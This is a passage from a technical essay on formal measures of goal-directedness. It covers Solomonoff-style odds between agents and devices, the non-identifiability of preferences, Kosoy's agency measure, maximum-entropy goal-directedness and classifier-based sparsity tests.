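This holds for every path of every length, so watching for longer cannot raise the odds above $2^c$. At first the evidence for "agent" can build up as it does on the grid. But the device mixture gradually shifts its weight to the device made of the planner and the right goal. From then on, both mixtures make the same predictions and the odds stop growing.

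Suppose that planning is a primitive of the reference machine. If a program starts with 1, the machine treats the rest as a utility function and acts on it, and if it starts with 0, the machine runs the rest as usual. Then $c$ is 1, the odds are at most two to one, and no system, whether a thermostat or a chess champion, can have a probability of more than two-thirds of being an agent. If the shortest planner instead takes 300 bits, the limit on the odds is $2^{300}$ to one, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a system can be classed as an agent with near certainty. A length of 300 bits is reasonable, since an interpreter for Tromp's language written in that language takes 232 bits.

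The path with two targets gave odds of 700 trillion to one, or about $2^{49}$. Odds this high were possible because none of the devices on the grid could contain a planner. If all computable devices were allowed, such odds could not arise on any machine where the planner and the maze together took fewer than 49 bits.

The bias of a Solomonoff prior soon disappears from its predictions with evidence, as Orseau and colleagues point out, but not from the odds between agent and device.

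The limit exists only because we leave the planner's $c$ bits out of an agent's description length. If we included them for each goal, its weight would be $2^{-(c+\ell(u))}$, the agent mixture could never exceed the device mixture, and the probability of "agent" could never exceed one-half. The main argument for leaving them out is that the observer already has a planner. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer goals by running their own planning abilities in reverse, and cite evidence that six-month-old infants already see simple human movements as goal-directed. But an observer who has a planner can use it in device descriptions too. Then $c$ is close to zero or one, and the limit is again about two-thirds.

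A better objection is that a device description consisting of a planner and a goal is the agent description under another name, so we should count the device as an agent. I think this is correct as far as it goes, but it changes the method.

 The observer would need to recognise which programs contain a planner, and behaviour alone does not reveal that.

The bound also needs a planner that a computer can run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that an optimal policy can be uncomputable even in a computable environment, because no general procedure can tell whether two actions are exactly equally good. Orseau and colleagues' agents face this problem because they divide their probability equally among tied actions. A near-optimal planner avoids it by estimating each action's value to within a small margin, ignoring rewards so distant that they hardly count, and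 taking the action with the highest estimate.

Orseau and colleagues also mention a version that amounts to "inverting" AIXI, and there the shared limit disappears. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine, so no program can serve as the planner. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could simulate it, give no reward while it followed its own policy, and give full reward as soon as it did anything else. For any one deterministic system that a program of $n$ bits reproduces, the odds are still at most $2^n$, because $M_d$ is at least $2^{-n}$ and $M_g$ is at most 1, but this limit depends on the complexity of the system.

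The other assumption is that $c$ includes a model of the environment. On the grid, agents choose their moves using their exact position and a full map, while devices see one cell ahead. A device that imitates an agent must therefore contain the map as well as the planner. The map adds little to $c$ for a maze, but it could add an enormous amount for a system that acts in a city. The limit then rises because the observer has given agents a detailed model without counting its complexity, whether or not the system has anything like it. If devices could consult the same map, $c$ would cover only the planner.

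### Devices disguised as agents

The translation also works in the other direction. Take any deterministic device $d$ and define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one $d$ would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal does exactly what the device does. Its utility function contains the program for $d$ and a wrapper of, say, $b$ bits that compares the actions. If all the devices are deterministic, then

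$$M_g \;\ge\; \frac{2^{-b}}{T+1}\, M_d$$

so the odds for "device" are at most $2^b(T+1)$. The factor of $1/(T+1)$ is the price of not knowing the agent's error rate. After 100 perfect steps it comes to less than 7 bits, so this limit rises with time, but slowly. The circling triangle was a device by about 28 bits after 25 steps. With all these disguised goals allowed, a verdict that strong would need a wrapper of at least 23 bits.

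Random devices do not fit this argument. Suppose a device goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, and never up or down. No goal reproduces this, because the agents share their errors equally among all the moves that are not best. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a related result for systems that try to make some event happen at least once: a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic. Random behaviour is never uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and whenever the mixture is optimal, each of them does equally well. For a deterministic system, one can always choose an environment in which any departure from its behaviour makes success impossible.

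McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and see it as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach, since being optimal for some goal does not make a system's behaviour distinctive. They also doubt that such a contrived goal would often be a useful explanation. The argument requires utility functions that can score any history, including the system's own actions. The grid experiments avoid the problem by allowing only four goals.

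Bayes' rule does penalise some empty goals. Abel and colleagues recall the old result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. But that goal makes all actions equally good, so it predicts no better than random guessing and loses to any description that predicts better. A disguised device predicts perfectly, so only the length of its goal counts against it.

### Charging for running time

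To weaken the limit of $2^c$, Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices, which penalizes a device that contains a planner for the planner's running time as well as its length. If the planner tries every sequence of 20 moves before each step, it considers about a trillion sequences, which adds 40 bits to the penalty under the version of Filan and colleagues. Because devices that imitate an agent are penalized this heavily, the odds for "agent" can go much higher.

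But agent descriptions still carry no penalty for planning time. This creates the opposite problem, because a slow device can avoid its time penalty by being redescribed as a goal. Suppose a device takes 1,000 computing steps for each of 1,000 actions. Its running time adds about 20 bits to the device description, while the unknown error rate adds about 10 bits to the agent description. If the wrapper that turns the device into a goal is shorter than 10 bits, the device looks like an agent simply because it is slow. Orseau and colleagues worry that "everything may look like an agent", and suggest doubling the penalty on goals, from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$, so that a disguised device's program length counts twice.

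The doubled penalty also applies to genuine goals. Suppose a system has a 40-bit goal, and its best device description is 50 bits long and takes about a million steps, which adds 20 bits. If both descriptions predict the behaviour equally well and we ignore the small penalty for the error rate, the agent description totals 40 bits and the device description 70, so the system counts as an agent. Doubling the penalty on the goal raises the agent description to 80 bits, and the system counts as a device. The problem doesn't require a factor of exactly two. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write the weight as $2^{-\lambda \ell(u)}$ for "some constant" $\lambda$. In this example, the system is an agent if $\lambda$ is below 1.75 and a device if it is above.

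The choice of speed prior matters too. Orseau and colleagues cite both Filan and colleagues' version and Jürgen Schmidhuber's original from 2002. Filan and colleagues show that the original gives an $n$-bit program that takes $t$ steps a weight of $2^{-2n}/t$, up to a constant factor, so a device's length already counts twice. Under that prior, the penalty for the device description in the example is 120 bits. The doubled penalty for the goal is only 80 bits, so the system counts as an agent again. Doubling the penalty on goals only matches the penalty on devices, so a slow device can again avoid its time penalty by being described as an agent.

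## Telling real goals from made-up ones

A heavier penalty on goals seemed necessary because we can make up a utility function, $U_\pi$, that rewards a system for following its own policy $\pi$, whatever that policy is. Even a stone pursues its own $U_\pi$ perfectly. Made-up beliefs can make behavior look rational just as well as made-up goals can. If we give the stone an ordinary goal and the certainty that moving leads to disaster, lying still is the rational choice. A footnote in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that any proposed measure needs some way to avoid this trivial result.

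Preferring short descriptions does not reliably pick out the real goal, even though the made-up goal $U_\pi$ contains a complete program for $\pi$. A real goal produces behaviour only with a planner, and the two together are also a program for $\pi$. The made-up goal needs only the shortest program for $\pi$, a few bits to compare actions, and a trivial planner. It is therefore at most a few bits longer than the real goal and planner together, and it is much shorter if $\pi$ has a short program that doesn't involve the real goal.

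### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work out what this means for human preferences. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses people's behavior to try to infer what they want. Most methods assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips. But real people make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer both a reward function, which scores each action in each state between −1 and 1, and a planner, which contains all of the person's biases.

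A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows $\pi$, what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot help. Their no-free-lunch result is that every reward function is still possible, because a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives is compatible with $\pi$ when paired with any $R$. For example, somebody who gives to charity every month could want the charity to succeed, want it to fail, or want nothing.

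This matters if a machine will act on the reward function it infers. A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible score and the score the policy gets. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this theorem to a machine that knows nothing about the planner. If the worst possible regret is 100 points, such a machine cannot guarantee a regret below 50.

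One referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, saw little novelty in this part and thought the contribution was the argument that followed. People usually get around no-free-lunch theorems by giving more weight to simple hypotheses, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here.

### Three pairs that are almost as short as possible

Consider a chess player who loses to beginners. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including this one:

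- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else. The player is fully rational and wanted to make exactly those losing moves.
- A perverse planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever $\pi$ does. The player hates those moves and always picks the most hated one.
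- An indifferent planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The player wants nothing and moves by rote.

To see how short these pairs are, take the shortest pair $(p^*, R^*)$ that is compatible with $\pi$. Applying $p^*$ to $R^*$ gives $\pi$, which takes very little extra code. Turning $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs is also easy, since it needs only a loop that finds a maximum, a comparison, a change of sign, or a function that ignores its input. If these conversions never add more than $c$ bits to a pair, then

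$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c$$

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "$c$-reasonable" if it satisfies this condition, and they expect $c$ to be small in ordinary programming languages.

They also show that simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that negates its reward function and then acts as $p$ would. The pair $(-p, -R)$ gives the same policy as $(p, R)$, and converting between them adds at most $c$ bits in either direction. So the description "wants to win and plays badly" is about as long as "wants to lose and plays well". The maze program that Filan described to Hubinger, with its misleading variable names, allowed the same two readings.

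Penalizing running time does not remove the degenerate pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, and another that adds the running time itself. The indifferent planner does not use its reward function, so it runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower if it cannot read the reward function's code, because with 20 legal moves it has to run $\pi$ 20 times to score them all. If planners can read that code, a planner can recognise this construction and run $\pi$ just once.

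Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. This excludes all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half can still meet the requirement.

### Whether the true pair is longer

None of this yet shows that a simplicity prior favours the wrong pair. If the true pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were each 20 bits longer, Solomonoff weights would favour the true pair over each of them by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, and they conjecture that the pair people would judge reasonable is much longer than the shortest one.

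They give three reasons. The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify the exact size of every such bias, because anyone who has the pair can calculate the person's regret in each state. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because regret is zero everywhere for the greedy and indifferent pairs and constant for the perverse one.

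People also judge rationality differently. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. A pair that somebody finds reasonable thus contains information about that person's culture and history as well as about the policy. The last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

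The argument about biases seems weaker than it looks. It shows that the true pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. The shortest program that outputs both the policy and its regret is about as long as the shortest program for the policy, plus the code needed to get the regret from that program. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner working on goals, the shortest program for the policy may already contain both, and a brief instruction about where to separate the planner from the goals would be enough. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it. Cultural variation is better evidence, since observers who divide the program in different places need extra bits to specify where, although picking one of a thousand possible divisions takes only 10 bits.

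The NeurIPS referee raised a similar objection, calling the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, though the authors' reply later seemed convincing. The referee also complained that $c$ might be large and that the paper gave no upper limit for it. Another referee pointed out that a paper about human behaviour included no experiments on humans.

Changing the language affects the two halves of the argument differently. "Wants to win but overlooks knight forks" is a short description for us because we already know a lot about how people think. In a language with human psychology built in, the shortest pair could be the true one, but the degenerate pairs would still be within $c$ bits of it as long as the conversions still took few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the extreme case of a language that encodes the true pair as a single 0 and makes all the others enormously long. Whether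 a pair is shorter than its reverse is especially sensitive to the language, since it could depend on whether the built-in instruction is "maximise" or "minimise".

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

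One objection is that the argument would also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. The universe could start out empty and have a law that lists everything that will happen, or the initial conditions could contain the whole list and the laws could do nothing. These theories are barely longer than the shortest one.

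Armstrong answers this in an essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can favour either theory over the other, but this does no harm, because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of somebody's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI would do very different things depending on which account it acted on. A comment under the essay gives an example. People who drink coffee every morning may want it, or they may want to give it up but be unable to wake up without it. By similar reasoning, people who have never tried heroin may be making a mistake, since they would want it once they had tried it.

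This is only a partial answer, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other conditions, and they can't learn that from a law that only lists actual events. A more important difference may be that physicists can change the initial conditions of an experiment while the laws stay fixed. Nobody can give a person a known reward function and watch what the planner does with it. Paying people to win a game comes close, but only if we assume they want the money.

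How much an observer can infer about an agent's preferences can depend heavily on what the observer assumes about the agent's planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can in general infer only which action the learner prefers in each state. If the observer assumes instead that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, so that better actions are exponentially more likely, the error in the inferred reward function has a guaranteed limit, which depends on how often the learner visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which people don't know.

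Another option is to look inside the system. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand could beat it. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has it. The two reward functions are exact opposites. We could tell which one Alice has by checking whether her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what its variables stood for.

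In a talk on the paper, Armstrong showed a complete diagram of an agent and pointed out that, without the labels, one could swap the knowledge box with the preferences box. Filan suggested from the audience that something in the head must do more than affect decisions to count as a preference. Armstrong agreed, and said that assumptions about an agent's structure remove a huge number of candidates but still leave too many.

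### Kosoy's measure

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy starts from a different comparison. Instead of adding the planner's length to the goal's, Kosoy measures how much a policy must contain beyond its goal in order to do as well as it does. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is some utility function $U$ and some prior $\zeta$ over environments such that every policy $\pi'$ that expects at least as much utility as $\pi$ satisfies

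$$C(\pi') \ge C(U) + D(\zeta) + g$$

Here $C$ is a cost in bits, and $D(\zeta)$ measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from a standard simplicity prior.

This excludes made-up goals. The utility function $U_\pi$ is about as complex as $\pi$ itself, and $\pi$ is one of the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$, so $g$ is about zero. With an empty reward function, every policy does equally well, including the simplest one, so $g$ is no more than about zero. The same is true of the perverse planner's reward function, since $\pi$ gets the worst possible score on it and any other policy would do at least as well. It is also true of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, a case that Rajcic and Søgaard use against purely behavioural definitions, because no policy would bring the stone any closer to the cheese.

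Kosoy's measure can exclude all of these because it has a normative assumption of its own, that a system is good at getting what it wants. For the chess player who loses to beginners, the goal of winning gives a $g$ of about zero, since very crude policies do just as well. A player who is trying to win but plays very badly therefore looks no more goal-directed than someone moving pieces at random.

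At first Kosoy thought that program length alone could not serve as the measure of complexity. The phrase "the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" describes the policy, and it is only a constant longer than the descriptions of $U$ and $\zeta$. No policy could then have a $g$ above that constant, for the same reason that the odds between agents and devices have a ceiling. Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as well. A program prints a circuit, and the circuit chooses the actions. The measure combines the program's length, the time and memory needed to print the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it, each with its own weight. Times enter as logarithms, so with suitable weights a search through $2^n$ possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing $n$ bits.

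### Chess and the price of time

Chess shows why it matters how heavily a simplicity prior penalizes running time. The rules and the goal of winning take little space to describe, and checking whether a position is checkmate is quick. A short program can also play perfectly by working backwards from every possible checkmate, but it would have to go through roughly $10^{44}$ legal positions. There may be a program of moderate length that plays perfectly in reasonable time, but nobody has found one.

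Suppose that the rules and the goal take 2,000 bits and $2^{10}$ steps to evaluate, and that the slow search takes 2,300 bits and $2^{150}$ steps. Suppose too that a fast program exists, with 2,900 bits and $2^{20}$ steps. Leaving aside memory and beliefs about the opponent, the cost of each program beyond the cost of the goal is:

| Price of each doubling of running time | Slow search | Fast program | Highest $g$ that the goal of winning allows |
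|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| 1 bit | 440 | 910 | 440 |
| 10 bits | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The choice of bit count changes $g$ by a factor of more than three, and above about 4.6 bits it also changes which program sets the limit. Finding a program that needs fewer bits would lower the known limit on $g$ but not $g$ itself, which depends on every program that plays as well as the player, including undiscovered ones. A table of perfect replies has the same $g$ as a search that makes the same moves, so $g$ measures optimizers in the behavioural sense, regardless of how they work.

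These figures are only upper limits. Showing that $g$ is high requires proving that no simpler program plays as well, and such proofs are rare. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, but their result does not settle how much time a 64-square board requires.

For many other search problems, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on the theory of computing, reported. If each doubling of running time adds one bit, the hypothesis would have guaranteed that running time adds at least $\delta n$ bits for any single 3-SAT program on the hardest large problems.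 The true number of bits is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$ once $n$ is large enough. If P and NP are different, which remains unproved, the number still outgrows every fixed multiple of $\log n$, but that is a much weaker guarantee.

### Doing without prices

Kosoy later realised that the measure can work with program length alone, provided that the agent's beliefs are a Solomonoff prior. The mixture of environments in that prior is uncomputable, even though each environment is computable. "The optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" therefore still defines the policy but is no longer a program for it, so $g$ no longer has a ceiling. If no computable policy can match $\pi$, then $\pi$'s $g$ is infinite, and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed.

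Kosoy's 2023 research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, contains a revised form called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U, M} \left( \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U, M) \right)$$

Here $M$ is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior serves as the agent's beliefs. The minimum is taken over every policy $\pi'$ whose expected utility under those beliefs is at least that of $\pi$. For a computable policy, $g$ is at most about $K(\pi)$. Kosoy interprets $g$ as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

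The main change is in how the measure penalizes beliefs. The earlier penalty, $D(\zeta)$, is the divergence of $\zeta$ from the standard prior, and it appears to be very small even for made-up beliefs. For example, a prior that gives 1% of its weight to the standard prior and 99% to a world where all reward stops after the first departure from $\pi$ has a divergence of less than 7 bits. If an agent with these beliefs is patient enough, following an arbitrary table of actions for a long time is nearly optimal, and any policy that does as well must contain much of the table. The table could therefore get a high $g$ even though it pursues no goal. The revised measure counts the length of a full description of $M$, and a machine built around the table takes about as many bits to describe as the table does.

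This stricter rule has an awkward consequence in chess. A perfect opponent takes about as many bits to describe as a perfect player, so if an agent expects such an opponent, describing its beliefs would use up most of its $g$.

Ignoring running time causes a more general problem. Perfect chess has a short program, so on the figures above its $g$ is at most 300 bits, even for an agent that is given its beliefs. A computable approximation of AIXI with a gigantic time limit could outperform anything that physics allows and still have a $g$ of a few hundred bits. Its program needs only the goal, a general search procedure and the time limit, and some numbers far too large to write out take only a few bits to define. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats the formula as tentative, and Kosoy expects to replace both the Solomonoff prior and Kolmogorov complexity with versions that limit computing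 resources.

### Changing the machine

Kosoy states that changing the reference machine changes $g$ by at most a constant. In the 2023 form, the agent's own machine $M$ already ranges over all universal machines, so only the lengths $K(\pi')$ and $K(U, M)$ change. Each changes by at most the translation constant $t$, so $g$ changes by at most $2t$.

An infinite $g$ thus remains infinite on every machine. An AIXI built on an ordinary machine keeps its infinite $g$, although its Legg-Hutter score can fall almost to zero. But every system that a computer could simulate has a finite $g$, including every thermostat, chess program and neural network. Changing the machine can raise one policy's $g$ by $2t$ and lower another's by $2t$, so two policies are certain to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than $4t$. If the translation constant $t$ is 829 bits, the length of Tromp's Brainfuck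 interpreter, the gap must exceed 3,316 bits. Perfect chess has a $g$ of 300 bits or less, so it could lose its lead over a thermostat.

A contrived machine can make the change as large as we like. Take a machine that prints one particular goal and set of beliefs when its input is 0, and runs ordinary programs only if a thousand 1s come first. Every policy then takes at least 1,000 bits to specify, while that goal and those beliefs together take one bit, so every policy, including a stone's, has a $g$ of at least 999. Conversely, a machine with a chess champion's policy built in as a one-bit program reduces the champion's $g$ to about zero.

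The penalty on computation is another choice that affects finite scores more than infinite ones. Kosoy thinks raising it can lower $g$ by at most a constant, and that a policy with infinite $g$ under a low penalty keeps it under a higher one. The chess example shows how far a finite $g$ can rise.

### Recovering the goal

Even an infinite $g$ does not identify a single goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy doubts that there is any canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, but expects the inferred goal to become more stable as $g$ grows. Kosoy conjectured that if the same AIXI policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then near any history one is a rescaled version of the other. A later note marks this version of the conjecture as false, though other versions may hold. It fails, for example, when the two utility functions differ only on histories that the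 policy never enters. If a perfect chess player never gives away its queen on the third move, giving the resulting positions somewhat lower utility changes none of its moves.

Kosoy hopes to use the measure to build an AI that infers a person's goals from their policy and then pursues them better than the person does. But the inference is presumably accurate only when $g$ is very high, and a person with such a high $g$ would already be close to optimal and need little help. Kosoy acknowledges that at a lower $g$, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

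## Measures that fix the set of goals in advance

Kosoy's measure requires program lengths because it covers every utility function, including those made up to fit the policy. An observer who decides beforehand which goals a system could have doesn't need to measure the length of each goal's description. Orseau and colleagues' balloon experiments did this with four equally weighted goals. Later measures use larger families of goals or replace the list of goals with a list of variables.

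### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score for how well a goal predicts a system's actions. In its running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and steps left or right. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The method does not assume that the mouse is perfect. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. Entropy measures randomness, so this is the maximum entropy policy. All these policies have the same form:

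$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the utility the mouse can expect from action $a$ in situation $s$. (In tasks with several steps, $Q$ also includes a bonus for randomness in later choices.) The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the mouse picks better actions. The mouse picks at random when $\beta$ is 0 and almost always picks the best action when $\beta$ is large.

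The score compares the best of these predictions with random guessing among the $|A|$ possible actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \left( \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|} \right)$$

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has $\beta = \ln 2$, which makes a step towards the cheese four times as likely as a step away. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. A mouse that always walks away from it gets the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative.

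Doubling the utility function does not change the score, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same policy. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten such choices, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare.

To find the best $\beta$, the algorithm starts with a guess and calculates $\pi_\beta$ by working backwards from the last step. If the real policy gets more utility than $\pi_\beta$, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and otherwise lowers it. This procedure approaches the maximum because every local maximum of the score in $\beta$ is also a global one. The procedure requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the system are not enough.

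### A narrow family and a wide one

When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score that any utility function in a family $F$ achieves:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_F(\pi) = \max_{U \in F} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

Adding a utility function to $F$ does not change the scores of those already in it, so the maximum can rise but never fall. There is no penalty for adding goals, however complicated they are, whereas in Orseau and colleagues' mixture extra goals take prior weight away from the others.

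We can see the effect by scoring five mice with two families of utility functions. In the narrow family, utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. In the wide family, it can also depend on which side the mouse ends up on.

| Mouse | Narrow family | Wide family |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time on either side | 0.19 | 0.19 |
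| Always goes to cheese on the left, and 60% of the time to cheese on the right | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

With the wide family, a toy mouse that can only turn left scores as high as one that always finds the cheese, because the wide family can reproduce any policy. If the utility of each move in each situation is the logarithm of the probability that the mouse makes it, then with $\beta = 1$ the exponential cancels the logarithm, and $\pi_\beta$ is exactly the mouse's policy. The score is then $\log |A|$ minus the policy's entropy, so it measures only how predictable the mouse is. Random devices can therefore be modeled as agents here, which was not possible when agents had a fixed error rate.

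*Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. The paper recommends using variables that exclude the actions. Even then, a high score does not show that a variable is the final goal rather than a step towards one. The paper proves that if a set of intermediate variables carries all of a system's influence on some target, the system scores at least as high for the intermediates as for the target. An agent that steers towards an outcome next week will therefore score at least as high for tomorrow's intermediate variables.

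The score also cannot separate goals that recommend the same moves. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, the mouse would take the same path under all three goals. An observer could separate them by replacing the cheese with other food, but would first have to think to include the type of food as a variable.

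The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* use a 4-by-10 grid called CliffWorld, where an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The family of utility functions is a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square. The experimenters enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time:

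| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to. The family's score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behavior better than the true reward does. In the first row, the family scores lower than the true reward, although the network can presumably represent that reward quite closely. This can happen because the search through the network's settings may miss the best ones, so the algorithm gives only a lower bound on the family's score.

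Another experiment made the agent move at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the family. The score is probably low because a random step near the cliff is a very bad mistake, and a high $\beta$ gives such mistakes almost no probability. A fixed error rate would have fitted this agent much better, so the result depends on the kind of mistake assumed, as it did for the triangle's detour.

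### Counting the rewards that fit a policy

Xu and Rivera ask how many goals a policy serves, instead of how well one goal predicts it. Imagine flipping a coin. On heads, we draw a reward function at random and calculate an optimal policy for it. On tails, we draw a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

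By Bayes' rule, $G$ equals the odds that the coin landed heads, given the policy. A classifier trained on labelled examples can estimate those odds. If it gives a 90% probability of heads, $G$ is 9.

Xu and Rivera choose the distribution of rewards by hand. They draw a separate reward for each transition between states, uniformly from −1 to 1. With the mouse's single choice, each move is equally likely to be the best one, so every deterministic policy has a $G$ of exactly 1, including always going to the cheese. Deterministic policies differ in $G$ only in environments where choices share later consequences.

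Xu and Rivera's results fit this. They generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions in which every action had a definite result and the agent could always stay where it was. In these environments, classifiers could partly distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The optimal policies stayed put less often and visited states with more exits, as expected if the best rewards are usually elsewhere. But when actions had randomly chosen probabilities of leading to each state, these differences largely disappeared. Out of 10,000 random reward functions, the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times.

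Xu and Rivera favour simple goals by using sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions. They compare policies optimal for sparse rewards with policies optimal for dense ones. Sparse rewards make a shorter list than dense ones, but the length of the list depends on how the observer divides the world into states.

Suppose a thermostat's world has 40 states, one for each degree from 0 to 39, and its goal rewards only 20 degrees. If we pick one state at random to reward, the chance of picking 20 degrees is 1 in 40. Now suppose each state also includes whether a lamp is on. There are now 80 states, and the same goal rewards two of them. If we pick two at random, the chance of picking this pair is 1 in 3,160. Specifying the goal now takes 11.6 bits instead of 5.3, although neither the thermostat nor the room has changed. Sparsity is in effect a description length in a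 language that can only list states. Measuring it doesn't require choosing a programming language, but the choice of states affects the result in a similar way.

The evidence that classifiers can detect sparse goals is weak. In the 10-state environments, Xu and Rivera's classifiers and features could not separate sparse rewards from dense ones. In a larger game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, a classifier did separate the training examples. But its ratings barely changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They suspected that the classifier was mostly detecting how often a policy stayed in place. When they raised the proportion of rewarded states from 1% to 10% in training, the classifier rated all the test policies as closer to sparse.

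They also tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on one random token per sequence. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the copies' internal activations. When tested on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier correctly ranked those scored on one token as the most sparse, followed by those scored on ten tokens and then those scored on every token.

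This is early evidence that the density of the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but it is not much evidence about goals, because all the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text. Rajcic and Søgaard tried an even simpler problem. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier that saw only the weights could not tell which task each network had learned. The two results are compatible, because activations may carry information that is hard to read from weights.

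### Changing what a system's actions do

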